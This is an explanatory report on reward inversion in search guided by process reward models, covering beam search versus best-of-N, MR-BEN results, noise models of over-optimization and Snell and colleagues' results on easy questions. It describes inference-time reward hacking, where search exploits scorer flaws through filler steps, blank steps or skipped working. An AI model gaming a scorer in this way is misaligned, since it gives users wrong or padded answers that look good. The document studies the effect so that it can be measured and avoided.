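# Reward inversion in search guided by process reward models: when higher-scored wrong reasoning paths displace correct ones

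## How a process reward model steers a step-by-step search

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a written solution. Researchers built early PRMs to grade mathematics written by language models, where one mistake can invalidate every step after it. The scores can also guide a solution as it is being written. A search program samples several possible next steps from the language model, scores them with the PRM, continues from the highest-scoring and discards the rest.

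Sometimes a flawed partial solution outscores a sound one and takes its place in the search. Experiments since 2024 have measured how often this happens and what makes it more likely. Most used open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, so the evidence for claims about guided search in general is fairly narrow.

The language model that writes the steps is called the *policy*. A step is the text between two separators, usually blank lines, and is typically a sentence or short paragraph of working. The problem and the steps written so far form a *prefix*. A prefix is *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the correct final answer. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) states this definition formally. Nobody can check every continuation, so experimenters estimate viability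 by having a model finish the solution several times and seeing whether any attempt reaches the correct answer.

### One round of the search

Step-level beam search, as used in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), scores K candidates in each round and keeps b of them. With K = 8 and b = 2, the search holds two prefixes. The policy samples text with some randomness, so it can extend each prefix by one step in four different ways (K/b = 4). This produces eight longer prefixes, called the *candidate pool*, and the PRM scores all of them. The search keeps the two with the highest scores, permanently discards the other six, and starts the next round from those two. It stops when the surviving paths have reached a final answer or the number of rounds hits a cap.

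The number of prefixes kept, b, is the *beam width*. Papers define this term differently, so their numbers are easy to misread. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses "beam width" for the number of continuations each surviving prefix receives. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both quantities. At width k, the search keeps k prefixes and extends each in k ways, so the pool holds k² candidates.

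*Best-of-N* is the simpler alternative. The policy writes N complete solutions independently, the scorer grades them, and the program returns the one with the highest grade. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested their PRM this way in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a model built on GPT-4, and the solutions their PRM ranked highest were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The PRM only chose among finished solutions and had no influence on what the policy wrote.

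Joo and Klabjan point out that best-of-N is a special case of beam search in which each kept prefix receives a single continuation, so nothing is pruned until the end. With a beam width of one, beam search becomes greedy and keeps only the top candidate after each step.

### What a step score stands for

A score of 0.8 on a step can mean either that the step is probably correct or that a solution continuing from it will probably reach the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), calls PRMs of the first kind correctness-based and those of the second kind value-based, and notes that a logically correct step isn't necessarily more likely to lead to a correct answer. For example, a step can be true but useless, or it can begin a valid approach that leads to algebra the policy can't finish. An incorrect step can still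 have a decent chance of leading to the right answer, because a policy sometimes makes a slip and repairs it two lines later.

For years the field used "correct step" without defining it. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines it with two axioms. A solution whose steps are all correct has the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step has the wrong one. It follows that a step is correct exactly when at least one correct solution contains it, so correctness and viability are the same thing. But the axioms rule out solutions that reach the right answer despite an incorrect step, whether by luck or because a later step repairs the error. Real models produce both kinds.

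The meaning of a PRM's score depends on its training labels, some of which come from people. For PRM800K, the dataset behind Lightman and colleagues' experiment, human labelers marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers knew the final answer but had no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly, because the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions end in the right answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

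Human labels on this scale are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with repeated completion. To label a step, they had a 7-billion-parameter model finish the solution eight times from that step and compared each result with the known answer. This yields *Monte Carlo labels*, in two versions:

- soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / (all completions)
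- hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

If three of the eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, using about 170,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 270,000 to problems from MATH. Both kinds of label measure the prospects of reaching a correct answer when one particular model completes the solution, which is one reason they can mislead.

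Step labels collected on one policy's solutions do not always work for another policy. Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K with their own policy, from Google's PaLM 2 family, and found that even best-of-N could exploit it easily. They suspected a mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's, and switched to Monte Carlo labels from their own model, so their step scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer.

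An *outcome value model* (OVM) estimates the same chance of success without step labels. It is trained on whole solutions marked right or wrong, and every prefix of a solution gets the same mark as the whole. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a theorem on why this works. With a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction for a prefix is the average outcome of the solutions that begin with it, which is the probability of ending correctly.

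### From step scores to a path score

A path of t steps has t scores, r₁ to rₜ. To rank paths, the search combines each path's scores into a single number using an *aggregation rule*. Four rules cover nearly all of the experiments.

| Rule | Path score after t steps | With step scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest step | rₜ | 0.80 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₜ) | 0.60 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₜ | 0.43 |
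| Average | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ) / t | 0.77 |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, interpreting it as the probability that every step is correct. Wang and colleagues used the minimum step score. Dalal and colleagues ranked prefixes by *latest-step scoring* (the first row of the table), and Snell and colleagues used the last step's score for finished answers too. The best choice differs from one PRM to another.

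A single search may use more than one aggregation rule. The beam search in *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the score of the newest step to choose which prefixes to keep, then an aggregate over all steps to choose which finished solution to return. If a paper reports only one aggregation rule for its search, that rule may apply to either choice.

### Reward inversion

Suppose a coat costs $48 after a 20% discount and the problem asks for the original price. The policy proposes two opening steps. One sets 0.8 times the original price equal to $48, which leads to the right answer, $60. The other makes the common mistake of adding 20% of $48 back on, which gives $57.60. The PRM scores the mistaken step 0.82 and the correct one 0.79. With a beam width of one, the search keeps the mistaken prefix and discards the correct one, so every candidate in the next round begins from $57.60.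 Later scores can't restore the discarded prefix, however accurate they are, so the search can recover only if the policy happens to go back and correct the mistake.

This is *reward inversion*: a wrong path receives a higher score than a correct one, and the search chooses it in the correct one's place. The term comes from Dalal and colleagues, who use it for single cases and also for the general condition in which widening a search makes its results worse. The margin can be tiny. In one selection they logged, on a biology question, the correct path lost by 0.009. The scorer in that case was the policy's own confidence in its text, measured on a logarithmic scale, and not a PRM. (In their experiments width one means that the policy writes a single step and nothing competes with it, so the coat example could not arise there at width one.)

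A wider beam gives correct prefixes some protection. At width four, a correct prefix drops out only if at least four others outscore it, and if the pool holds several viable prefixes, the search fails only when it loses all of them. But a wider beam usually comes with a larger pool, which gives more wrong candidates a chance to score too high. *Over-optimization* occurs when a search selects so strongly by an imperfect score that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Reward inversion is the form this problem takes in a single selection.

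Inversions also occur in best-of-N, though they are a greater concern in search. If the two coat solutions were finished texts scored 0.82 and 0.79, best-of-2 would return $57.60, and the user would still get a wrong answer.

After an inversion, best-of-N still has the correct solution on its list, where a better scorer or a vote among the answers could recover it. A step-by-step search that discards the correct path never finishes writing that solution, so there is nothing to recover. Joo and Klabjan add that a wrongly low score permanently prunes a promising branch, while a wrongly high one wastes computation on a hopeless branch. In a greedy search with eight candidates per round, one inversion puts the same flaw into all eight of the next candidates, whereas in best-of-8 a flaw in one solution doesn't affect the other seven.

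Best-of-N ranks candidates once, whereas a ten-step search ranks them ten times and can discard a correct path each time. If each round had an independent 5% risk of losing the last viable prefix, the search would lose it in about 40% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Scores are also least reliable in the early rounds, because the final answer is still far off. Joo and Klabjan model this by letting the scorer's error shrink as the solution gets longer.

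Concentrating the search on high-scoring prefixes can also help, which is why people keep doing it. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) paused 64 attempts at a hard competition problem midway, ranked them with a small scorer that takes the model's internal activations as input, and generated 64 continuations of the top-ranked prefix alone. Of these, 87.5% were correct, compared with 6.2% of independent attempts. This result comes from one problem, where the top-ranked prefix was a good one. If it had been a bad one, all 64 continuations would have started from it.

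### Worse than what?

Whether a guided search has failed depends on the comparison, and the studies use different ones.

The weakest baseline is a *single sample*, one solution that the policy writes with no selection. Dalal and colleagues compare their search against it. At width four, their search examines up to 16 candidates per step, so if it does worse than a single sample, the extra work has done net harm.

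Snell and colleagues compare search against best-of-N with the same scorer and roughly the same amount of generated text. They use a weighted version of best-of-N, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. This comparison is the most relevant one for someone who already has a PRM, because it tests whether applying the PRM during generation works better than applying it only at the end. A search can easily beat a single sample and still do worse than best-of-N.

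Yu and colleagues measure *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions produced is correct. They compare the coverage of a search that returns b finished solutions with that of b independent samples drawn without a scorer. This isolates the effect of pruning, because a mistake in mid-search can lower coverage but a mistake in the final ranking can't. The comparison gives the search more computation: with eight candidates for every surviving path, it generates roughly eight times as much text per finished solution. But it also puts the search at a disadvantage, because coverage counts correct answers that nobody has identified, which a user can't use without an answer key or a checker. A search with poor coverage may still return the better single answer.

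### Guided search in 2026

The best-known reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, write long chains of reasoning without a PRM. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning on automatically checked results became central to these systems, since a computer can often check the final result in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate relative of beam search, among unsuccessful attempts. Its objections to PRMs mainly concern training, where a policy learns to exploit the PRM and retraining the PRM takes more resources. It also reports that tree search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers when the model is used. Liu and colleagues similarly find that PRMs often beat outcome-only scorers for choosing and searching among solutions, but that their advantage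 in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

So PRM-guided search is still used mostly to get better results from a fixed, often small, policy and to test new PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 5.6% in beam search over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used open scorer. *GPRM* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter PRM with a 7-billion-parameter policy and eight candidates. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 50.1 under best-of-8 to 55.0 under greedy guided search, while tokens per problem rose from about 163,000 to 262,000. An older PRM gained nothing from the switch (49.6 under best-of-8, 49.4 under search). The new PRM gained little when it scored steps without access to what came after them (47.8 under best-of-8, 48.6 under search).

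Yang and colleagues adapt the search for models that already reason at length. They use their activation-reading scorer instead of a compute-heavy PRM, wait until a trace is long enough to judge, and then periodically replace the weakest traces with branches from the strongest. They report gains of up to 6.7 percentage points over methods that only prune.

Results are less consistent outside mathematics. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the use of search in code generation, document retrieval, software agents and the production of training data, where solutions found by search become examples for the next model. They judge search most effective where a program can verify the final result. PRMs trained on mathematics transfer poorly to other subjects. When Zeng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to weight votes among sampled answers, accuracy rose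 4.8 points over plain voting in mathematics but 0.7 across the other subjects. For open-ended questions, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a language model as the scorer, rating each partial answer from 0 to 100. Larger budgets improved results in every setting tested, but with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, search did worse than letting the model answer directly, especially at smaller budgets.

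## Beam search on MR-BEN: a noisy scorer compared with a trained one

In the March 2026 study that introduced the term reward inversion, Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two scorers. The first was *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is under a language model. It needs no training, because the search prefers the text with the highest probability under the policy. The second was the Math-Shepherd PRM, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels.

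A wider beam improved all three policies when the PRM was the scorer, but with perplexity it made two worse and left the third unchanged. Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for the widest beam worth using. Their results suggest that the choice of scorer matters a lot, but the formula is less well supported because one of its assumptions largely determines the answer.

### The setup

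The policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Beam widths ranged from 1 (a single unscored sample) to 4 (pools of up to 16 candidates). Solutions could have up to 24 steps, and the sampling temperature was always 0.7.

Dalal and colleagues used latest-step scoring as the aggregation rule in every run. They computed perplexity over the question and all the steps so far, so the latest perplexity score already covered the whole path.

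The questions come from *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a model can grade a written solution and find its first mistake. Each of its 5,975 items pairs a question with a solution by GPT-3.5, Claude 2 or Mistral-Medium. Dalal and colleagues had their policies answer the questions instead, and they divide the set into ten subjects. They report 5,975 questions, but that is the number of question-solution pairs. One question can appear with several solutions, so there are fewer distinct questions.

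All items except 238 coding problems are single-choice, so a flawed path can reach the right answer by luck. Only 918 items, about 15%, are mathematics, the one subject on which Wang and colleagues trained the PRM. The rest cover logic, biology, chemistry, medicine, physics and coding, so most of the items were outside the PRM's training subject.

### The results

The tables give the percentage of correct answers averaged over subjects, with the standard error across subjects and repeated runs. With perplexity as the scorer:

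| Policy | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change, width 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | +0.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | −5.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | −3.9 |

With the Math-Shepherd PRM:

| Policy | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change, width 1 to 4 |
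|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 | +3.4 |
| Llama | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 | +8.9 |

The width-one columns should agree, since no scorer is involved there, and they do to within half a point.

The tables give better evidence that the PRM helped than that perplexity did harm. If the two figures in each comparison are independent, Llama's 5.4-point drop under perplexity is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's 3.9-point drop about 1.2, while the PRM gains are each around two. This test is crude because the standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects. A subject-by-subject comparison would be more precise.

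In this experiment, no PRM-guided search at widths two to four did worse than a single sample (width one), although Mistral dipped at width three. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that finding the PRM's turning point, if it has one, would require wider beams.

Mistral gained the most from the PRM. This could be because it had the most room to improve or because the PRM is itself a fine-tuned Mistral model. The comparison is only with a single sample, not best-of-N.

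### The traced inversions

Dalal and colleagues logged individual selections for Mistral on high-school biology, with perplexity as the scorer, to see how the failures happen. In this subject, the search scored 59.7% at width four and 63.0% at width one.

The biology selection already mentioned, in which the correct path lost by 0.009, came at the second step, with 12 candidates in the pool. The top-scored path had answered C, which was wrong, with a score of −3.0405. The runner-up had answered A, which was right, with −3.0496. (Scores closer to zero mean lower perplexity.)

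A beam of width four ordinarily keeps the best four candidates, so the runner-up should have survived, yet it appears in the log as rejected. Both paths had already given an answer, so the runner-up was probably rejected when the search chose which finished path to return. If so, this inversion happened between complete solutions, as it could have in best-of-N, and is not an example of a search cutting off a correct path before it was finished.

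Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that the search got right at width one and wrong at width four. In these cases the width-four path consistently had the better score. They list four pairs, the first from the question just described:

| Question | Correct path, width 1 | Wrong path, width 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf68a215 | −6.71 | −2.84 | 3.87 |
| c1eacc33 | −4.65 | −2.19 | 2.46 |
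| 5c9182fd | −3.70 | −2.53 | 1.17 |
| 681201fd | −4.49 | −2.82 | 1.67 |

These differences are hundreds of times larger than 0.009, but they are weak evidence of inversion. The two paths in each row come from separate runs, so the search never chose between them. The search selects paths for their high scores at width four but accepts whatever the policy generates at width one, so the width-four path would usually score higher even if it were the correct one. A fair test would include the questions where widening turned a wrong answer into a right one, and compare the score advantage there.

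Dalal and colleagues propose using the *score margin*, the gap between the top two candidates' scores in a selection, as a warning sign. Of 2,770 biology selections scored by perplexity, 44.3% had a margin below 0.1, which they interpret as the search choosing almost at random in those rounds. They recommend checking margins in a small trial run, which takes little effort because it needs no answer key.

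That is a reasonable first check, but it can raise false alarms. If the top two candidates are both correct, a tiny margin does no harm. Whether 0.1 is small also depends on how widely the scores spread. Under perplexity, some of the closeness may arise because every candidate shares the question and many share their earlier steps, so one new step changes only part of the average. Comparing the margins with those of the PRM on the same questions would show whether small margins distinguish a bad scorer from a good one.

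### From noisy scores to a largest useful width

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) described the statistical effect behind the formula in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied programs that learn by estimating the value of each available action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. If every estimate is right on average but has some random error, the highest estimate tends to be one with a positive error, so the maximum is too high on average.

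They calculated that, for n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. That is ε/3 for two actions and 0.88ε for sixteen.

In their setting, the inflated value does damage directly because the program uses it to update its other estimates. In a beam search, inflation does harm only if it lets a wrong candidate outscore a correct one. If all sixteen candidates are correct, the answer is still right even though the winner's score is too high. The derivation therefore has to compare the scores of correct and wrong candidates.

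Dalal and colleagues start from a simple model of a score:

score = quality + noise

The noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Exactly one of the n candidates in the pool is correct, and its average score is Δ higher than that of the wrong ones.

1. The chance that one candidate's noise exceeds t standard deviations is very roughly e^(−t²/2). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, about one should exceed that level when (n − 1)e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 log(n − 1)).
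2. The best wrong candidate therefore gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from luck. The correct candidate is a single draw and gains nothing on average.
3. The advantage left to the correct candidate is Δ − σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which shrinks as the pool grows.
4. It reaches zero at n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), the largest useful pool. A beam of width k has a pool of k², so the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down.

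The ratio Δ/σ measures how well the scorer separates correct candidates from wrong ones. The next table applies the formula to three values of this ratio. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the exact average maximum of normal noise, because √(2 log(n − 1)) overestimates it for small pools.

| Δ/σ | Chance that a correct candidate outscores one wrong candidate | n̂ | Largest width | Pool with exact maximum | Largest width |
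|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2.6 | 1 | about 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 92% | 8.4 | 2 | about 28 | 5 |
| 3 | 98% | 91 | 9 | about 450 | 21 |

The limit rises steeply with the quality of the scorer, so Dalal and colleagues conclude that improving the scorer helps more than widening the beam. But the approximation alone changes the calculated widths by a factor of two or more, so they are too imprecise to use for planning. Dalal and colleagues do not claim that the limit can be computed exactly from data.

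They did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer. They inferred the largest useful widths, one for perplexity and four or more for the PRM, from the tables alone. By the formula, a useful width of four requires Δ/σ of at least 2.33, so the PRM would have to rank a correct candidate above a wrong one about 95% of the time (89% if the exact maximum is used). That is a high rate to expect from a mathematics PRM on biology and logic questions. Anyone with the logged scores and an answer key could check whether the PRM reaches it.

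The formula also covers only whether the correct candidate ranks first, so it doesn't account for a wider beam's ability to keep that candidate at a lower rank. With Δ/σ = 1 and one correct candidate among sixteen, the correct one ranks first in 26% of selections and in the top four in 61%.

The accompanying theorem sets an upper bound on the chance that a wrong candidate wins. The bound reaches 100% at n̂, where it no longer limits how often the search can fail, so the theorem does not show that wider search does harm either.

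### Does a larger pool make a mistake more likely?

The most important assumption is that the pool holds exactly one correct candidate, however large it gets. Every added candidate is therefore wrong, so accuracy starts at 100% in a pool of one and can only fall, whatever the values of Δ and σ. The model can't produce an optimum because it leaves out the possibility that some extra candidates are correct, which is the reason for sampling them.

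Dalal and colleagues call the assumption conservative because additional correct candidates make selection easier. But dropping it can reverse the direction of the effect. The argument below is this report's own.

Suppose instead that each candidate is correct with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. As before, the scores have normal noise with the same σ for both groups, and correct candidates score higher on average by Δ > 0. Let the wrong candidates' average score be zero, and let f_c(s) and f_w(s) be the probability densities of the score s among correct and wrong candidates.

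1. A candidate with score s is correct with probability h(s) = p·f_c(s) / [p·f_c(s) + (1 − p)·f_w(s)].
2. For normal noise, f_c(s)/f_w(s) = exp[(Δs − Δ²/2)/σ²]. This ratio rises with s, so h(s) rises too.
3. The candidates are independent, so the others' lower scores carry no further information about whether the top one is correct. The accuracy of the selection is the average of h at the top score.
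4. Adding a candidate can raise the top score but never lower it. Accuracy therefore rises with n, for any p between 0 and 1.

The next table shows how much this matters. The first two rows use the same scorer, with Δ/σ = 1, and differ only in how many correct candidates the pool contains. The third row uses different noise and is for a later example.

| Accuracy of the top-scored candidate | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
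|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one correct candidate in the pool | 100% | 76% | 55% | 26% | 11% |
| Each candidate correct with p = 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 74% | 86% | 92% |
| As above, but wrong scores vary twice as much | 50% | 59% | 58% | 40% | 16% |

By the formula, a scorer with Δ/σ = 1 supports no search. But with a fixed p, the same scorer raises accuracy from 50% to 86% in a pool of sixteen. So a mediocre scorer could have produced the PRM gains on MR-BEN, even if it ranked fewer than 95% of pairs correctly.

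A fixed p is the more natural assumption when one policy generates all the candidates, because doubling the number of samples doubles the expected number of correct ones. It is still imperfect, because candidates that extend the same prefix share its mistakes and are not independent. The proof is also limited to a single selection that keeps one candidate, whereas a full search makes many selections and its errors can accumulate.

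In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version for best-of-N using the scorer's ROC curve. For every cutoff, the curve plots the share of correct answers that score above that cutoff against the share of wrong answers that do. Its slope at any cutoff equals f_c/f_w at that score. If the slope only falls as the cutoff is lowered, the curve is concave, and accuracy never falls as N grows.

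They also give an exact formula. Let F be the share of wrong answers above a given cutoff and T(F) the share of correct answers above it. A random answer falls below the cutoff with probability ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)). Accuracy with N samples is then

1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong answer scores highest. That answer could be any of the N, an answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so it applies to PRM outputs between 0 and 1 as well as to normally distributed scores. Dorner and colleagues tested it on individual grade-school problems, with 1,000 sampled answers for each and Qwen3 and Llama models as scorers, and its predictions were close to the measured accuracy.

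### When wrong candidates hold the top scores

Widening can therefore hurt within a single selection only if candidates with very high scores are less likely to be correct than those with moderately high scores. This can happen even when correct candidates score higher on average.

In the table's third row, for example, the scores of wrong candidates have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, those of correct candidates have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and half of all candidates are correct. A candidate that scores 1 is correct with probability 0.69. At a score of 3 the probability is 0.45, and at 5 it is 0.015, because scores that high come almost entirely from wrong candidates, whose scores vary more. In small pools the top score is usually moderate, so accuracy rises at first and peaks at 59% with three candidates. In larger pools the top score is more often extreme, and by sixteen candidates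 accuracy has dropped to 40%, worse than picking at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out this case in general. With normal scores, where μ is a group's mean and σ its standard deviation, accuracy first rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread. The turn comes at roughly

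n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

This formula is similar to the one for n̂, but its denominator contains the difference between the two spreads instead of the noise. When the spreads are equal, the turning point is at infinity, which agrees with the proof above. Small differences hardly matter in practice. If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1.2 and 1, the turning point is at about 270,000 candidates. To bring it down to the 16 candidates of a width-four beam, the spreads must differ by at least 0.42 times the difference in means. Yano and colleagues say that the formula gives only a rough scale. For the earlier example it gives 1.6, while the exact peak is at three.

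Real scorers sometimes show this pattern. Yano and colleagues used six reward models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and answering model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. These reward models score complete answers, so the finding may not apply to step scores.

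Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, look at how often extreme errors occur. They also treat a score as quality plus error, and assume the two are independent. If extreme errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed noise, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising quality. If extreme errors are common, the selected items are, in the limit, no better than unselected ones. The example above differs because its errors are not independent of quality. Accuracy can fall below that of a random pick only if the size of the errors depends on whether the answer is wrong. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice. They also examined two open reward models and found mostly normal-looking scores, so common extreme errors are not the most likely explanation for a decline.

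Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality under best-of-n can change as the pool of answers grows: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Their claim that quality can change direction at most once, whatever its relation to the score, is too strong. If good and bad answers occupy alternating bands of the score scale, accuracy can rise, fall and rise again as larger pools reach each band.

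None of this shows what happened to Llama and Mistral under perplexity. Wrong paths may have had more extreme scores. Perplexity may also have favored wrong paths on average, in which case Δ is negative and adding candidates hurts from the start. A third possibility is that the damage built up over successive rounds. Measuring Δ and both spreads on the logged candidates would distinguish the first two explanations.

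### What a pilot run can reveal

Besides checking margins, Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing width two with width one on a small set of problems. If accuracy doesn't improve at width two, they advise against widening the beam further.

Good results from such a trial can mislead. For best-of-N, Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N can be compatible with eventual accuracy near zero or near 100%. Their formula gives the gain from one sample to two as p(1 − p)(2a − 1), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct and a is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. The scorer affects this gain only through how it ranks an average pair, and pairs rarely contain the extreme scores that determine which answer is chosen from a large pool.

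In the example where wrong candidates' scores vary more, a single sample is right 50% of the time. Selecting once from the four candidates at width two raises accuracy to 58%, but selecting from the sixteen at width four lowers it to 40%. A trial at width two alone would therefore make the search look successful.

Yano and colleagues offer a check that needs no answer key. Their program fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores collected so far and treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. On the problems where accuracy declined, this beat ordinary best-of-N and used fewer samples. But it needs at least 32 samples, twice the largest pool in the MR-BEN experiment, and it fails if the wrong answers form the higher-scoring group. With an answer key, a more direct test is to draw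 pools as large as the planned search will use and count how often the top-scored candidates are correct.

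## Searches that do worse on easy questions as they grow

On MR-BEN, the largest candidate pool held 16 paths, and no search guided by a PRM did worse than a single sample. Snell and colleagues had tested pools of up to 256 in August 2024. Their beam search beat best-of-N on fairly hard mathematics questions, but its accuracy on easy ones fell as the pool grew. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) later found that best-of-N can also do badly on easy questions, and traced part of the problem to wrong answers that occur rarely but score very high.

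### Beam search with up to 256 candidates

Snell and colleagues used a PaLM 2 model as the policy and tested on 500 MATH problems. They trained the PRM on soft Monte Carlo labels, sampling 16 solutions to each training question and 16 completions from every step.

The budget N was both the number of candidates in each round and the number of finished solutions. One version of the search generated four continuations of each surviving prefix, so at N = 256 it kept 64 prefixes. Another generated √N continuations of each, so at the same budget it kept 16. Both versions ended with the weighted vote described earlier, and best-of-N used the same vote on N independent solutions.

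At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. The paper graphs these accuracies but doesn't give exact percentages.

To see which questions were responsible, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions to each question, ranked the questions by the share of correct solutions and divided them into five equal groups. They then compared the four-continuation search with best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256:

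| Difficulty level | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search gets worse at higher budgets; best-of-N does not |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search consistently beats best-of-N |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither method makes much progress |

Averaged over all questions, the two methods performed about equally at high budgets, which hid the opposite trends. Picking the better method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the budget, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples used to estimate each question's difficulty.

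They suggest that the PRM already judges most easy questions correctly, so selecting more aggressively by its scores mainly amplifies irrelevant features that it has learned to reward. On harder questions, the policy seldom finds a correct path on its own, and the search can steer it toward one. This explanation fits the results, but they offer it as intuition and did not test it.

The 2025 conference version cites two reproductions with open models, Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* and *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), to support its main claim that extra computation at answering time can help more than a larger model. This claim is broader than the decline on easy questions.

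### Filler, blank steps and skipped work

Snell and colleagues found that heavy search sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps. Other solutions were only one or two steps long. One of their examples asks how many daps equal 42 baps, if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The search found the right answer, 40, and then kept going:

| Step | PRM score |
|---|---|
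| 1 dap is 1.75 yaps | 0.21 |
| 1 yap is 0.6 baps | 0.32 |
| A remark that these values give the answer | 0.31 |
| 42 baps are 70 yaps | 0.60 |
| 70 yaps are 40 daps | 0.87 |
| The answer is 40 | 0.92 |
| "And we're done!", repetitions of the answer and a blank step | 0.90–0.91 |
| More blank steps | 0.64 |

This PRM estimates the chance of a right final answer. Announcing that the work is done doesn't change that chance, so the announcement scores about as high as the answer did. The score has no penalty for wasted steps, so a path that has stated its answer can add filler and stay in the beam while unfinished paths with lower scores drop out. That did no harm here because 40 is correct, but a wrong answer that the PRM scores highly could stay in the beam the same way.

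The scores in the table may also explain why very short solutions do well. The first two steps are correct but score only 0.21 and 0.32, probably because so much work remains. The search compares all the candidates in a round directly, even when some are further along than others. A candidate that skips the working and gives a plausible wrong answer in round two therefore needs only a score above 0.32 to outrank the correct partial solution.

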